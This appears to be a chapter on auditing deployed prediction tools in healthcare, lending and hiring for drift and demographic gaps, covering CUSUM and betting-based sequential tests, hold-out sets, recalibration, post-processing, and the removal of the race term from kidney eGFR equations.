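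Organizations can count a tool's decisions without any outcome data. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis tool whose alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic, after which it was temporarily out of use. A hospital can notice a jump like that within days, but it can't tell from the count alone whether the patients are sicker or the tool is wrong. Alluhaibi cites evidence that a tool's calibration and day-to-day operation can drift before its ranking ability visibly falls.

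Some methods estimate performance itself. The simplest adds up the predicted risks. If a lender approves 500 people with a 4% risk of default and 500 with a 10% risk, it expects 70 defaults. If next year's borrowers are 300 at 4% and 700 at 10%, it expects 82. This works when only the mix of borrowers has changed. If a recession also raises the true risks to 6% and 15%, about 123 borrowers will default, but the estimate will still be 82.

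Another method works backwards from the number of flags to how common the outcome has become. A tool that flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of well ones will flag a share of all patients equal to

0.8 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the proportion who are ill. If the tool used to flag 17% of patients and now flags 24%, *p* has risen from 10% to 20%. That conclusion depends on ill and well patients still looking the way they did before. If a new laboratory machine has made well patients' results look abnormal, the formula will report an epidemic that does not exist.

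Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested whether a model's outputs can be used to detect harmful changes in its data. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They compared the model's outputs for different sets of patients, without using the patients' outcomes. At one hospital, doctors had begun ordering fewer blood tests for heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer). The method detected both changes, which mattered because the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. At two other hospitals, a switch to a more sensitive test for heart damage produced no detectable shift.

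The method detected no shift when it compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones. It did detect a shift in April 2020, during the first wave, when it used a moving window of 14 days. Averaging over a long period had hidden a short, sharp change, much as averaging over all applicants hides a change in one group.

All these methods depend on an assumption about what has stayed the same, and only outcomes can confirm it. The methods are useful for deciding when to look more closely, but an estimate that shows no problem is weak evidence that a tool still works.

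### When a tool changes its own records

Even complete outcome records can mislead, because people act on the scores. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and in many patients the blood pressure never falls.

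Suppose the alert goes off for 100 patients who would each have a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients then have the predicted event, so the tool appears to overstate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains it on these records, the new version will put such patients' risk at 20%. Their scores may then fall below the level that triggers the alert. If so, doctors will no longer treat them early, and their risk will go back to 40%.

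Repeatedly retraining a model can produce a score that is accurate but harmful. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50% if untreated and 10% with full treatment. The score might converge on 30%, prompting a milder treatment that keeps the actual risk at 30%. An auditor would find no error, even though full treatment could have reduced the risk to 10%.

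Feedback can also make a bad prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers an artificial lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model, the predicted chance falls to zero. If the machines have since improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out because it never uses the machines on them.

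A lender that retrains only on people it accepted has the same problem, which is a form of selective labels. If it stops lending to self-employed people during a recession, it will have no new records showing that their incomes have recovered. Selection can also create false signs of drift. A lender that compares this month's applicants with the approved borrowers in its training data will find a difference even if the applicants have not changed, because its earlier refusals kept riskier people out of that data.

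Something other than doctors' use of the score probably caused the fall in precision at Veterans Affairs. Doctors were using the new version by 2019, and if it had been keeping flagged patients out of hospital, their outcomes should have improved more than everyone else's. But between the patients scored in December 2018 and those scored in December 2019, the outcome became about 15% less common among flagged patients and about 24% less common among the rest.

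Hospitals can't always make such a comparison, but they can record what doctors did after each alert. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest that if doctors usually follow a tool's advice and its predictions then look too high, the tool may be succeeding. They also recommend models that predict a patient's risk under each possible treatment. Such models require good treatment records and strong assumptions about why doctors chose each treatment.

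### Holding cases out and accepting some at random

A more reliable solution is to keep a *hold-out set* of people whom the tool doesn't influence. In a hospital, doctors treat these patients as usual without seeing their scores. The hospital then retrains the model only on these patients, because their outcomes reflect ordinary care. It can't instead use patients who were scored but not treated, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

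The obvious objection to a hold-out set is that the hospital withholds information that could help someone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Because aspirin carries a small risk, doctors use the score to decide who should take it. Some women in a hold-out set would develop pre-eclampsia because they weren't given aspirin.

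Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to hold anyone out can do more harm, because the score then becomes inaccurate for every patient. With a hold-out set, the harm falls mostly on the patients in it. They prove that under certain assumptions, total harm need only grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of patients. Serving eight times as many patients would then cause about four times as much harm, whereas a score with a fixed bias would cause eight times as much. However, the proof compares only totals, which may not justify the hold-out set to a woman who develops pre-eclampsia because she was in it.

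Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that how the hospital chooses the patients affects both the ethics and the statistics. A random sample of all patients gives the best data and spreads the burden evenly across races and sexes, but the patients have not consented. Choosing whole hospitals at random means that doctors treat everyone in a hospital alike, but patients' care then depends on where they live, and the chosen hospitals may be unrepresentative. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices but produces a biased sample. If one group volunteers more than others, it takes on more of the risk, and the new model may be less accurate for the groups that volunteered less.

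Hospitals can also run a trial that randomly assigns wards or whole hospitals to use the tool or not, and compares patients' outcomes. This measures whether the tool helps, which checking its predictions cannot do. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive, sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. The ethical objection is weakest before launch, when nobody knows whether the tool helps.

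For lenders and employers, the equivalent is the lottery for refused applicants described earlier. A lender that permanently runs a small lottery can also see changes in the number of good borrowers it refuses. The objection is still that some of the people the lottery selects will default and damage their credit records. The lender could limit the lottery to applicants just below the cut-off, who are less likely to default, but it would then learn nothing about applicants with lower scores.

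An employer's lottery does less harm to the people it selects, since they lose an afternoon if the interview is wasted. But if an employer gives two of its 20 interview places to randomly chosen applicants, two people whom the tool ranked higher lose their chance, and they will probably never know why.

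## Tracking group gaps through repeated checks

A lender can use the significance test described earlier to check one month's approval gap, but if it reruns the test every month, it can't treat each significant result as a real change.

### Why rerunning a test raises false alarms

Testing every month makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many groups does. With 24 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, a lender with no real gap has about a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. Staff must investigate each one, and after several they may stop taking alarms seriously.

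Each month, some auditors retest all the data collected so far. False alarms build up more slowly this way because the tests share data, but an auditor who keeps testing long enough will still get one.

The usual correction for testing many groups, making each test stricter, also works for repeated checks. Running all 24 tests at about the 0.2% level keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. But the lender then needs about twice as many applicants a month to have the same chance of detecting a real gap, and it has to decide in advance how many tests to run. Because each test uses only one month's data, a modest gap could also last for years without being significant in any single month.

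### Adding up small excesses

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence over from one month to the next. The auditor chooses an allowance *k* and an alarm limit *h*, both in percentage points here, and updates a running total *S* every month:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + gap − *k*)

The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds *h*. For example, a lender might set *k* at 3.5 and *h* at 4, and its approval gap might then rise from 2 points to 5.

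| Month | Gap | Gap − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| February | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| March | 5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| April | 5 | +1.5 | 3.0 |
| May | 5 | +1.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the third month of the wider gap. A rule that required a single month above 6 points would never trigger an alarm. Because *S* cannot fall below zero, a long run of good months doesn't offset a later rise. Auditors often set *k* halfway between the gap they accept and the gap they want to catch, as in this example.

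Measured gaps also vary by chance. Suppose the lender gets about 550 applications a month from each group and approves around half. The measured gap would then typically differ from the true one by about 3 points. With *h* at 4, the lender would get a false alarm about every 17 months even if the true gap stayed at 2 points. Raising *h* to 12 would reduce this to about one in 28 years, but the lender would then take about eight months to detect a rise in the true gap to 5 points. A rule that judges each month separately and gives equally few false alarms would take about 25 months.

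CUSUM is a common way to monitor surgeons, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, which describes a version that updates a running total after every operation. The method also suits a small group of patients. To check whether a tool's miss rate has risen from 20% to 30%, an auditor adds ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or 0.41, for each ill patient the tool misses and subtracts ln(0.8 ÷ 0.7), or 0.13, for each one it catches. On average, the total falls if the miss rate is 20% and rises if it is 30%, and the auditor can check it without waiting for the end of the month.

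*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied CUSUM to gaps in selection rates. The monitor counts only the part of a gap above 11 points and raises an alarm once the accumulated excess passes 10, so a steady gap of 13 points triggers it in the sixth period. Amazon's commercial monitoring service, SageMaker Clarify, instead checks each period separately. Narla tested the monitor on a simulated shift in which models adjusted to narrow their gaps lost 60% of the improvement. It could distinguish models that had never met a 10-point standard from those that met it and later slipped. Narla did not observe drift in a working system.

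An alarm limit that works for one population may fail for another. In *KAISEN*, Roy and colleagues used CUSUM to track error gaps between commercially insured patients and those who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. They simulated 16 diseases in three cohorts, for a total of 48 runs, and measured the gap in windows of 1,200 patients. Halfway through each run, they made the model miss more ill patients in the uninsured and Medicaid group.

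| Alarm limit | Changes caught, out of 48 | Average delay when caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 | 1.5 windows | 59 |
| Middle | 40 | 2.5 windows | 27 |
| High | 38 | 2.9 windows | 11 |

At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The monitor set its limit according to how much the gap had varied in the first eight windows, so noisy early data led to a high limit that could hide a real change. These results come entirely from synthetic patients and do not guarantee a false-alarm rate for a hospital.

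An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that hospitals investigate with the tool's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians before deciding what to correct. Another method, Bayesian change-point detection, estimates when a change happened. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that the method depends on prior assumptions that are rarely reliable in medicine.

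### Betting that a tool is unfair

CUSUM makes false alarms rare, but one will come eventually if monitoring never stops. A *sequential test* can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the auditor looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one around an imaginary gambler who bets that a tool favours one group:

1. The gambler starts with $1 and chooses a stake, such as 0.2, before seeing any decisions.
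2. The auditor draws one decision at random from each group. If the tool approved only the Group A applicant, the gambler's money grows by 20%. If it approved only the Group B applicant, the money shrinks by 20%. Otherwise nothing changes.
3. The gambler adjusts the stake in light of the results so far and bets again. A negative stake is a bet that the tool favours Group B.
4. The auditor raises an alarm if the money ever reaches $20.

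If the tool approves both groups at the same rate, wins and losses are equally likely, so no betting strategy can raise the gambler's average wealth above $1. At most one such gambler in 20 can reach $20, because otherwise the average would exceed $1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks.

The gambler's money tends to grow if the tool is unfair. If the approval rates are 60% and 50%, the gambler wins on 30% of pairs and loses on 20%. With a stake of 0.2, the money typically grows by about 1% per pair and reaches $20 after about 300 pairs. If the rates are 52% and 50%, reaching $20 takes about 7,500 pairs even with the best stake.

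An auditor who wants to tolerate small gaps can subtract the tolerance from every bet. The test remains valid when the applicants or the model change, but it is only guaranteed to detect a gap that persists. The test requires either a random sample of decisions from each group or knowledge of how the sample was selected.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on records of credit defaults, US census data and health insurance data, not on a live system. Rerunning an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. A corrected version, which halved the permitted error rate at each new test, usually took longer than the betting method to detect unfair models.

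### Running estimates with error bounds

An organisation may also want to know how large the gap is at any moment. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update an estimate and its error range after every event. In one version, the range has a stated probability, such as 95%, of containing the true value at any given moment. In the other, there is a 95% probability that the ranges contain the true value at every moment, which requires wider ranges. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) explains that a monitor of the first kind will almost surely be wrong at least once if it runs forever.

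Both guarantees assume that the system is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state, such as an applicant's group and credit score. They also assume that these probabilities stay fixed. If the monitor can observe only part of the state, the system must already have settled into a stable pattern, and the auditor must know an upper limit on how long that takes. Retraining the tool can break these assumptions, and the estimate may then blend the old model's behaviour with the new one's.

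Henzinger and colleagues tested a prototype on standard research examples of bank lending and college admissions. Each update took less than a millisecond, but the test did not involve a working bank or college. A monitor cannot predict future outcomes without some assumptions. Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor can always calculate the average of past outcomes exactly, but cannot infer the long-run average if the system might change at any time.

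Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, came closer to a live test. Their tool plots gaps as records arrive and warns when one crosses a threshold, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms. They ran it on real moderation decisions that Google's app store had reported to an EU database in December 2025. The store consistently automated more than 90% of decisions about Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. A lender or employer with a similar weekly pattern would need to compare whole weeks, because otherwise the change at weekends could trigger an alarm every week.

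### Auditing with limited access

An outside auditor may only be able to submit cases and read the answers. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured how many queries such an auditor needs to decide whether a gap exceeds 5 percentage points. After each answer, their test compares how well the results so far fit a gap above 5 points with how well they fit a smaller one. It stops when one explanation fits sufficiently better, or after 4,000 queries. They based the stopping limits on error rates of 5% and 20%, but do not claim the test achieves those rates exactly.

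The study compared men with women, using census data and models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the average number of queries for two of the models, both with selection-rate gaps above the limit.

| True gap | Decisions only | Predicted probabilities | Raw scores before conversion to probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
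| 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

Richer access helped most when the gap was close to the limit. However, an auditor who uses scores compares average scores, which can differ between groups even when decisions do not.

Gaps in sensitivity were harder to judge. For a model with a true sensitivity gap of 7.5 points, the decisions-only audit was inconclusive in 80% of runs, and access to scores did not reliably help. Yet an auditor who tracked only selection rates could miss a serious problem. One model trained to equalise selection rates had a gap of 0.4 points in those rates but 32 points in sensitivity. None of these models was in use.

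### What small groups cost

Sensitivity is expensive to monitor because only people who have the outcome count towards it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (change)²

people with the outcome in each of the two periods compared, where *p* is the average of the two sensitivities. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this is 7.85 × 0.375 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 people. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients and a tenth of its members have the outcome, the hospital has to score about 29,000 patients in each period. At 1,000 patients a month, each period would last almost two and a half years. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take nearly four times as many patients.

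These figures are for a decline within one group. To detect an equally large change in the gap between two equally small groups, the hospital would need about twice as many people from each. If the hospital knew from extensive earlier records that sensitivity in one group was 80%, it would need only about 140 people with the outcome from the new period to detect a fall to 70% in that group.

Many datasets are far smaller than these sizes. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, the smallest racial group had an average of nine patients with the disease in the test data, and the test could reliably detect only gaps of 60 percentage points or more.

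CUSUM and sequential tests can catch a large change early, but they cannot make up for a lack of cases. Hospitals that use the same tool could pool their records, although this might hide a problem that affects only one of them. A hospital could also lower the alarm limit for small groups and accept more false alarms. Keeping the same false-alarm rate for every group means that a decline takes longest to detect in the smallest groups, even though equal rates seem even-handed.

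### Models that keep changing

If the gap between groups widens after an owner updates a tool, the cause may be the new model or a change in the applicants. An auditor can separate the two effects by keeping the original model and running both versions on the same people. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows in simulations that this comparison can still mislead if the auditor records only the size of each gap and not its direction.

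When there is no real gap between groups, chance still produces small gaps in both directions, which cancel out over time. Recording only the size of each gap makes them all positive, so the average gap looks larger than zero. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original model has the same 50% rate in both groups, and the update raises one group's rate to 55%, so the true gap grows by 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other each period, the average estimate is an increase of only about 3 points, because chance inflates the original model's gap much more than the updated one's. Adding more periods of the same size makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce this error.

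The method used to calculate the error range also affects an audit's conclusions. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits and compared two standard ways of calculating a 95% range from the same data. One range contained the true change 92% of the time and the other 85%, although both were equally wide. The less reliable method produced more definite conclusions, both correct (376 versus 78) and wrong (43 versus 3). Thirteen of its 43 wrong conclusions were that updating had narrowed the gap by more than half a point. A company could therefore get favorable results about its updates more often by choosing the less reliable method.

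In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) work out which updates would leave the gap in selection rates unchanged. The auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions and doesn't need to know what kind of model made them. However, the owner must disclose the family of models the replacement will come from, such as a particular type of neural network. A *weak* audit finds one model in that family with the same gap as the current model, and a *strong* audit finds all such models. In both cases, the auditor chooses the margin of error and the probability of staying within it.

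The number of decisions needed for a weak audit depends on the *SP dimension*, a measure of how many distinct patterns of unequal treatment the family can produce (SP stands for statistical parity, or equal selection rates). The minimum grows in proportion to

SP dimension ÷ (margin of error)²

so halving the margin takes about four times as many decisions. The SP dimension is never larger than the corresponding measure of how hard it is to learn a model from the family, which means that the auditor does not have to reconstruct the whole model to check its gap. If the family is unlimited in its flexibility, however, no sample is large enough.

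Ajarra and Basu tested the method on the COMPAS records and a set of student grades rather than on a live system. They replaced a simple statistical model with either a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the student data.

The guarantee covers a new model only if all the cases still come from the same population. A lender that updates its model because a recession has changed its applicant pool would need a new audit. The guarantee also fails if the owner installs a model from outside the disclosed family. An approved update only has to preserve the existing gap, so an owner could replace an unfair model with an equally unfair one.

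## Correcting a model in use

The owner of a tool first has to find out what is causing a gap between demographic groups, because fixing the wrong cause can leave the gap as wide as before.

| Source of the gap | How to check | Usual repair | What the repair leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Compare people with equal scores on another measure of need or merit | Choose a new target and retrain | Errors in the records of the new target |
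| Labels | Have reviewers who can't see names judge some past cases again | Relabel, or use a less subjective outcome | Missing outcomes for rejected people |
| An input | Rescore the same people without it | Remove it or measure it better | Other inputs that carry the same information |
| Training sample | See whether a group's accuracy improves as its records are added | Collect more records or reweight | Thin files, where each record has little in it |
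| Cut-off | Compare selection rates at several cut-offs | Move the cut-off for everyone | Inaccurate scores |
| Drift | Compare each group's results with those at launch | Recalibrate or retrain | Decisions already made |

If there are several causes, it makes sense to start with the target and the labels, because every later check relies on them being correct. The tool that ranked patients by cost was already calibrated for both races, so recalibrating it would have changed little. The racial gap narrowed when the developer added health to the target.

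### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It suits a model that still ranks people well but predicts risks that are too high or too low. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes this as a common result of moving a model to a new setting.

Suppose patients scored at 10% now have the outcome 15% of the time. The usual correction adds the same amount to every patient's *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of no outcome. The log-odds are ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90), or −2.20, for a 10% risk and −1.73 for a 15% risk. Adding the difference, about 0.46, raises a 10% risk to 15%, a 2% risk to 3.1% and a 50% risk to 61%.

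This correction raises everyone's predicted risk but keeps their ranking the same. The Veterans Affairs score flags the top 10% of patients whatever their predicted risks, so the correction would not change who gets flagged. A lender that refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would refuse many more applicants, because anyone whose old score was above about 6.5% would now be over the limit.

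If high risks are wrong by a different amount from low ones, the analyst can also change the slope:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

A *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. More flexible methods fit a curve instead of a straight line, but they need more data.

A single correction for everyone can hide a difference between groups. If the patients scored at 10% come equally from two groups, and 10% of Group A and 20% of Group B have the outcome, adding 0.46 to the log-odds raises every patient's predicted risk to 15%, which is too high for Group A and too low for Group B. The correct adjustment is zero for Group A and 0.81 for Group B.

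Davis and colleagues updated their surgical models with software that selected the smallest change that worked, choosing among leaving the model unchanged, shifting its level, changing its slope and fitting a curve. Over ten years, the software recalibrated the readmission model six times, the pneumonia model four times and the mortality model twice. Recalibrating the readmission model returned the accuracy gap between men and women to about its original size, but the model identified a smaller share of the patients who were readmitted than it had at launch. The pneumonia model's calibration improved more for men, who had 91% of the operations, than for women, and the racial gap in accuracy remained.

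### Retraining and reweighting

Recalibration can't help if the model has the wrong weights, for example because an input no longer predicts the outcome. The owner then has to retrain the model on newer records. Meng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, recommend adjusting the level and slope first and retraining part or all of the model only if that fails.

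Retraining on new records doesn't necessarily narrow a gap between groups. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found that retraining improved overall performance at predicting prolonged opioid use but still left the risk underestimated for patients who had taken opioids before. Retraining can also build the effects of a model's past decisions into the model, as with the blood-pressure alert.

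*Reweighting* makes some records count for more during training. If a group supplies 5% of the records, counting each of them 19 times gives the group as much influence as everyone else combined. This adds no new information, so a few unusual cases in that group can distort the result.

Another version, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, weights each combination of group and label by the number of cases expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. The postcode lender's officers approved 450 of 1,000 applicants. If approval were unrelated to group, they would have approved 225 from each group, but they approved 300 from Group A and 150 from Group B. Each approval therefore counts 0.75 times for Group A and 1.5 times for Group B, and each refusal counts 1.38 times for Group A and 0.79 times for Group B. With these weights, the approval rate is 45% in both postcodes.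 The tool no longer favours the North, but it also has no basis for ranking applicants, and the lender still needs records of who repaid.

Alluhaibi cites chest X-ray research in which adding copies of under-represented cases greatly reduced the racial gap in missed disease. However, Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data seemed to remove a gap on the usual measures, while data from résumé audits showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

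### Constraints during training

A developer can also make the software count a gap between groups as a kind of error. Training then minimises

prediction error + *λ* × gap

where *λ* sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap. Choosing *λ* is another value choice. In a related method, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and the first model incurs a penalty whenever the guess is right.

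Both methods narrow only the gap the developer chose to measure. They also require access to the training process, which employers and hospitals that buy their tools usually don't have.

### Cut-offs that differ by group

*Post-processing* changes the scores or cut-offs after training, so a buyer can do it without the vendor's help. In the earlier example of two bell curves, a shared cut-off selected 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B. Lowering Group B's cut-off by a quarter of a standard deviation would select 50% of each group.

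Separate cut-offs by race or sex are legally difficult because they are disparate treatment. Since 1991, US law has explicitly forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Many lenders would also have to guess each applicant's race before applying cut-offs by race.

Developers can avoid separate cut-offs by using group data only during training, so that the finished tool applies one formula to everyone. The law is less settled on whether this can still count as disparate treatment, and New Haven's loss in the Supreme Court makes employers cautious about any change made because of race.

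Some medical tools openly adjust for group membership. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, describe how older UK heart-risk scores were calibrated unevenly across White, South Asian and Black British patients. Later scores added ethnicity, deprivation and other illnesses as inputs. Including a protected characteristic can therefore make predictions more accurate for a minority, although the kidney equations described below had the opposite effect.

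### Post-processing in eight settings

Narla's study, published in September 2026, applied one post-processing tool, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, to models in eight settings. The tool chooses a cut-off for each group and sometimes decides borderline cases partly at random. Narla noticed the randomness when identical runs gave different answers.

The adjustment was tested on 21 combinations of model and setting. It narrowed the gap in selection rates between the highest and lowest groups in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was originally above 20 percentage points. When the original gap was below 5 points, the adjustment widened it in 3 of 4 cases. Some of the results follow, in percentage points.

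| Setting and model | Groups compared | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | Race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Criminal justice, gradient boosting | Race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Criminal justice, logistic regression | Race | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| School grades, random forest | Sex | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| Health survey, logistic regression | Race | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Health survey, random forest | Race | 8.9 | 25.3 |
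| Farm lending, gradient boosting | Business type | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Consumer lending, logistic regression | Income | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Most of the failures on large gaps came from how the gaps were measured. The criminal justice test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so a few people determined the gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the adjustment narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. The exception was the random forest for school grades. It fitted its training records almost perfectly, and the tool had set the model's cut-offs using those same records. With cut-offs set on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

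There is little evidence for the finding about small gaps. Two of the three gaps that widened concern types of farm business, which are not protected groups, and the third grew by only a tenth of a point. The eight settings also use only seven sources of data, because two use the same law school records. It is still sensible to leave a very small gap alone, since there is little to gain from adjusting it.

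A smaller gap did not always mean better treatment for the disadvantaged group. One model of Lending Club loans predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter, although the poorest quarter defaulted only 1.4 times as often. The adjustment brought the ratio of predictions to 0.97 by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when about 20% of borrowers defaulted. A lender that acted on those predictions would refuse many more poor borrowers than before. Part of the increase in predicted defaults may be unrelated to fairness, because the tool also switched to a different measure of accuracy when it set the cut-offs.

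The same complication affects how much accuracy the models lose. On the law school data, two models lost 15 to 16 percentage points and a third lost only one, for nearly the same reduction in the gap. On the health survey data, the loss was 7 to 13 points.

### Whether a repair lasts

A correction fitted to last year's data may not work this year. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) proves that this depends partly on which gap between groups the correction closed. The paper considers cases where the outcome becomes more or less common within each group, but people with the outcome look the same in the data as they did before, and so do people without it.

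The hospital tool described earlier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of well ones, so it flags 17% of all patients when 10% are ill and 24% when 20% are ill. If illness doubles from 10% to 20% in Group B but stays at 10% in Group A, the selection rates differ by 7 percentage points, even though the tool is unchanged and its error rates are still equal across the groups. Precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, also differs, at 47% for Group A and 67% for Group B.

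Asiaee and Aryan show that no useful tool can keep selection rates equal through such a change unless the shifts in the two groups exactly offset each other. They propose estimating the new outcome rates and resetting each group's cut-off, which raises the same legal difficulty. Equal selection rates may also be the wrong aim for a hospital, which should flag more people in a sicker group.

Their guarantee for error rates fails if an input changes meaning, as when a laboratory replaces a test. There is little evidence from credit. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) simulated a recession and found that racial gaps in selection rates varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points, and that recalibrating the model for each group narrowed them without making its ranking less accurate.

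The best evidence from a system in use comes from property tax. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines Cook County, Illinois, where officials had long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. The county introduced a new valuation model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. In Chicago, the model removed about half of the distortion, and the improvement lasted for the two years studied.

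In the southern suburbs, the same model made no detectable difference. Prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods had nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive ones rose by about a quarter. Official values stayed fixed between reassessments, so these price changes had already corrected part of the distortion before the new model was introduced. Price growth then stalled in 2023, which left the new values too high in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. Someone who studied only one of these areas would have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changing house prices. Liu argues that model owners should retest when the market changes. Earnest's settlement includes several triggers for retesting, though most concern changes to the company's models or rules.

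### The race term in kidney equations

Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is the *estimated glomerular filtration rate*, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse function. For decades, widely used US equations also included race. Studies from the 1990s had found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass. According to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the equations gave Black patients results about 16% to 18% higher than those of other patients with the same creatinine level.

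A higher estimate made the disease look milder. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains that this could delay diagnosis, treatment and referral for a transplant. The higher estimate also affected the queue for kidneys from deceased donors, which depends largely on waiting time. A patient who is not on dialysis starts to build up waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20.

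A Black patient whose eGFR would be 18 without the race term gets 20.9 with it, because the term raises the figure by 16%. That is above the cutoff of 20, so the patient's waiting time for a kidney transplant doesn't start. It starts only when the figure without the race term falls to about 17.2. If that figure falls by 3 points a year, the race term delays the start by about 11 months.

A national task force began to reconsider the equations in 2020, and a new version without race appeared in September 2021. The new version reduced the error but also changed how it was distributed between groups. Its developers found that it tended to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate it in others.

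From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant rules, banned equations with a race term. But *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not apply to Black patients already on the waiting list, who kept the late start dates the old equations had given them.

### Giving back waiting time

The network's board approved a remedy that December. It took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Transplant programmes had a year to check everyone on their lists and apply to backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom the old equations had delayed. One patient interviewed by Good Morning America had her start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

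By June 2025, 21,119 people had received extra time, a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. The start of the policy coincided with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. The study was not a randomised trial, but HCPLive reports that transplants from deceased donors increased, while those from living donors, which don't depend on the queue, did not. This difference supports the view that the policy caused the increase.

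Some people harmed by the equations did not receive the extra time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital.

| Outcome by April 2024 | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

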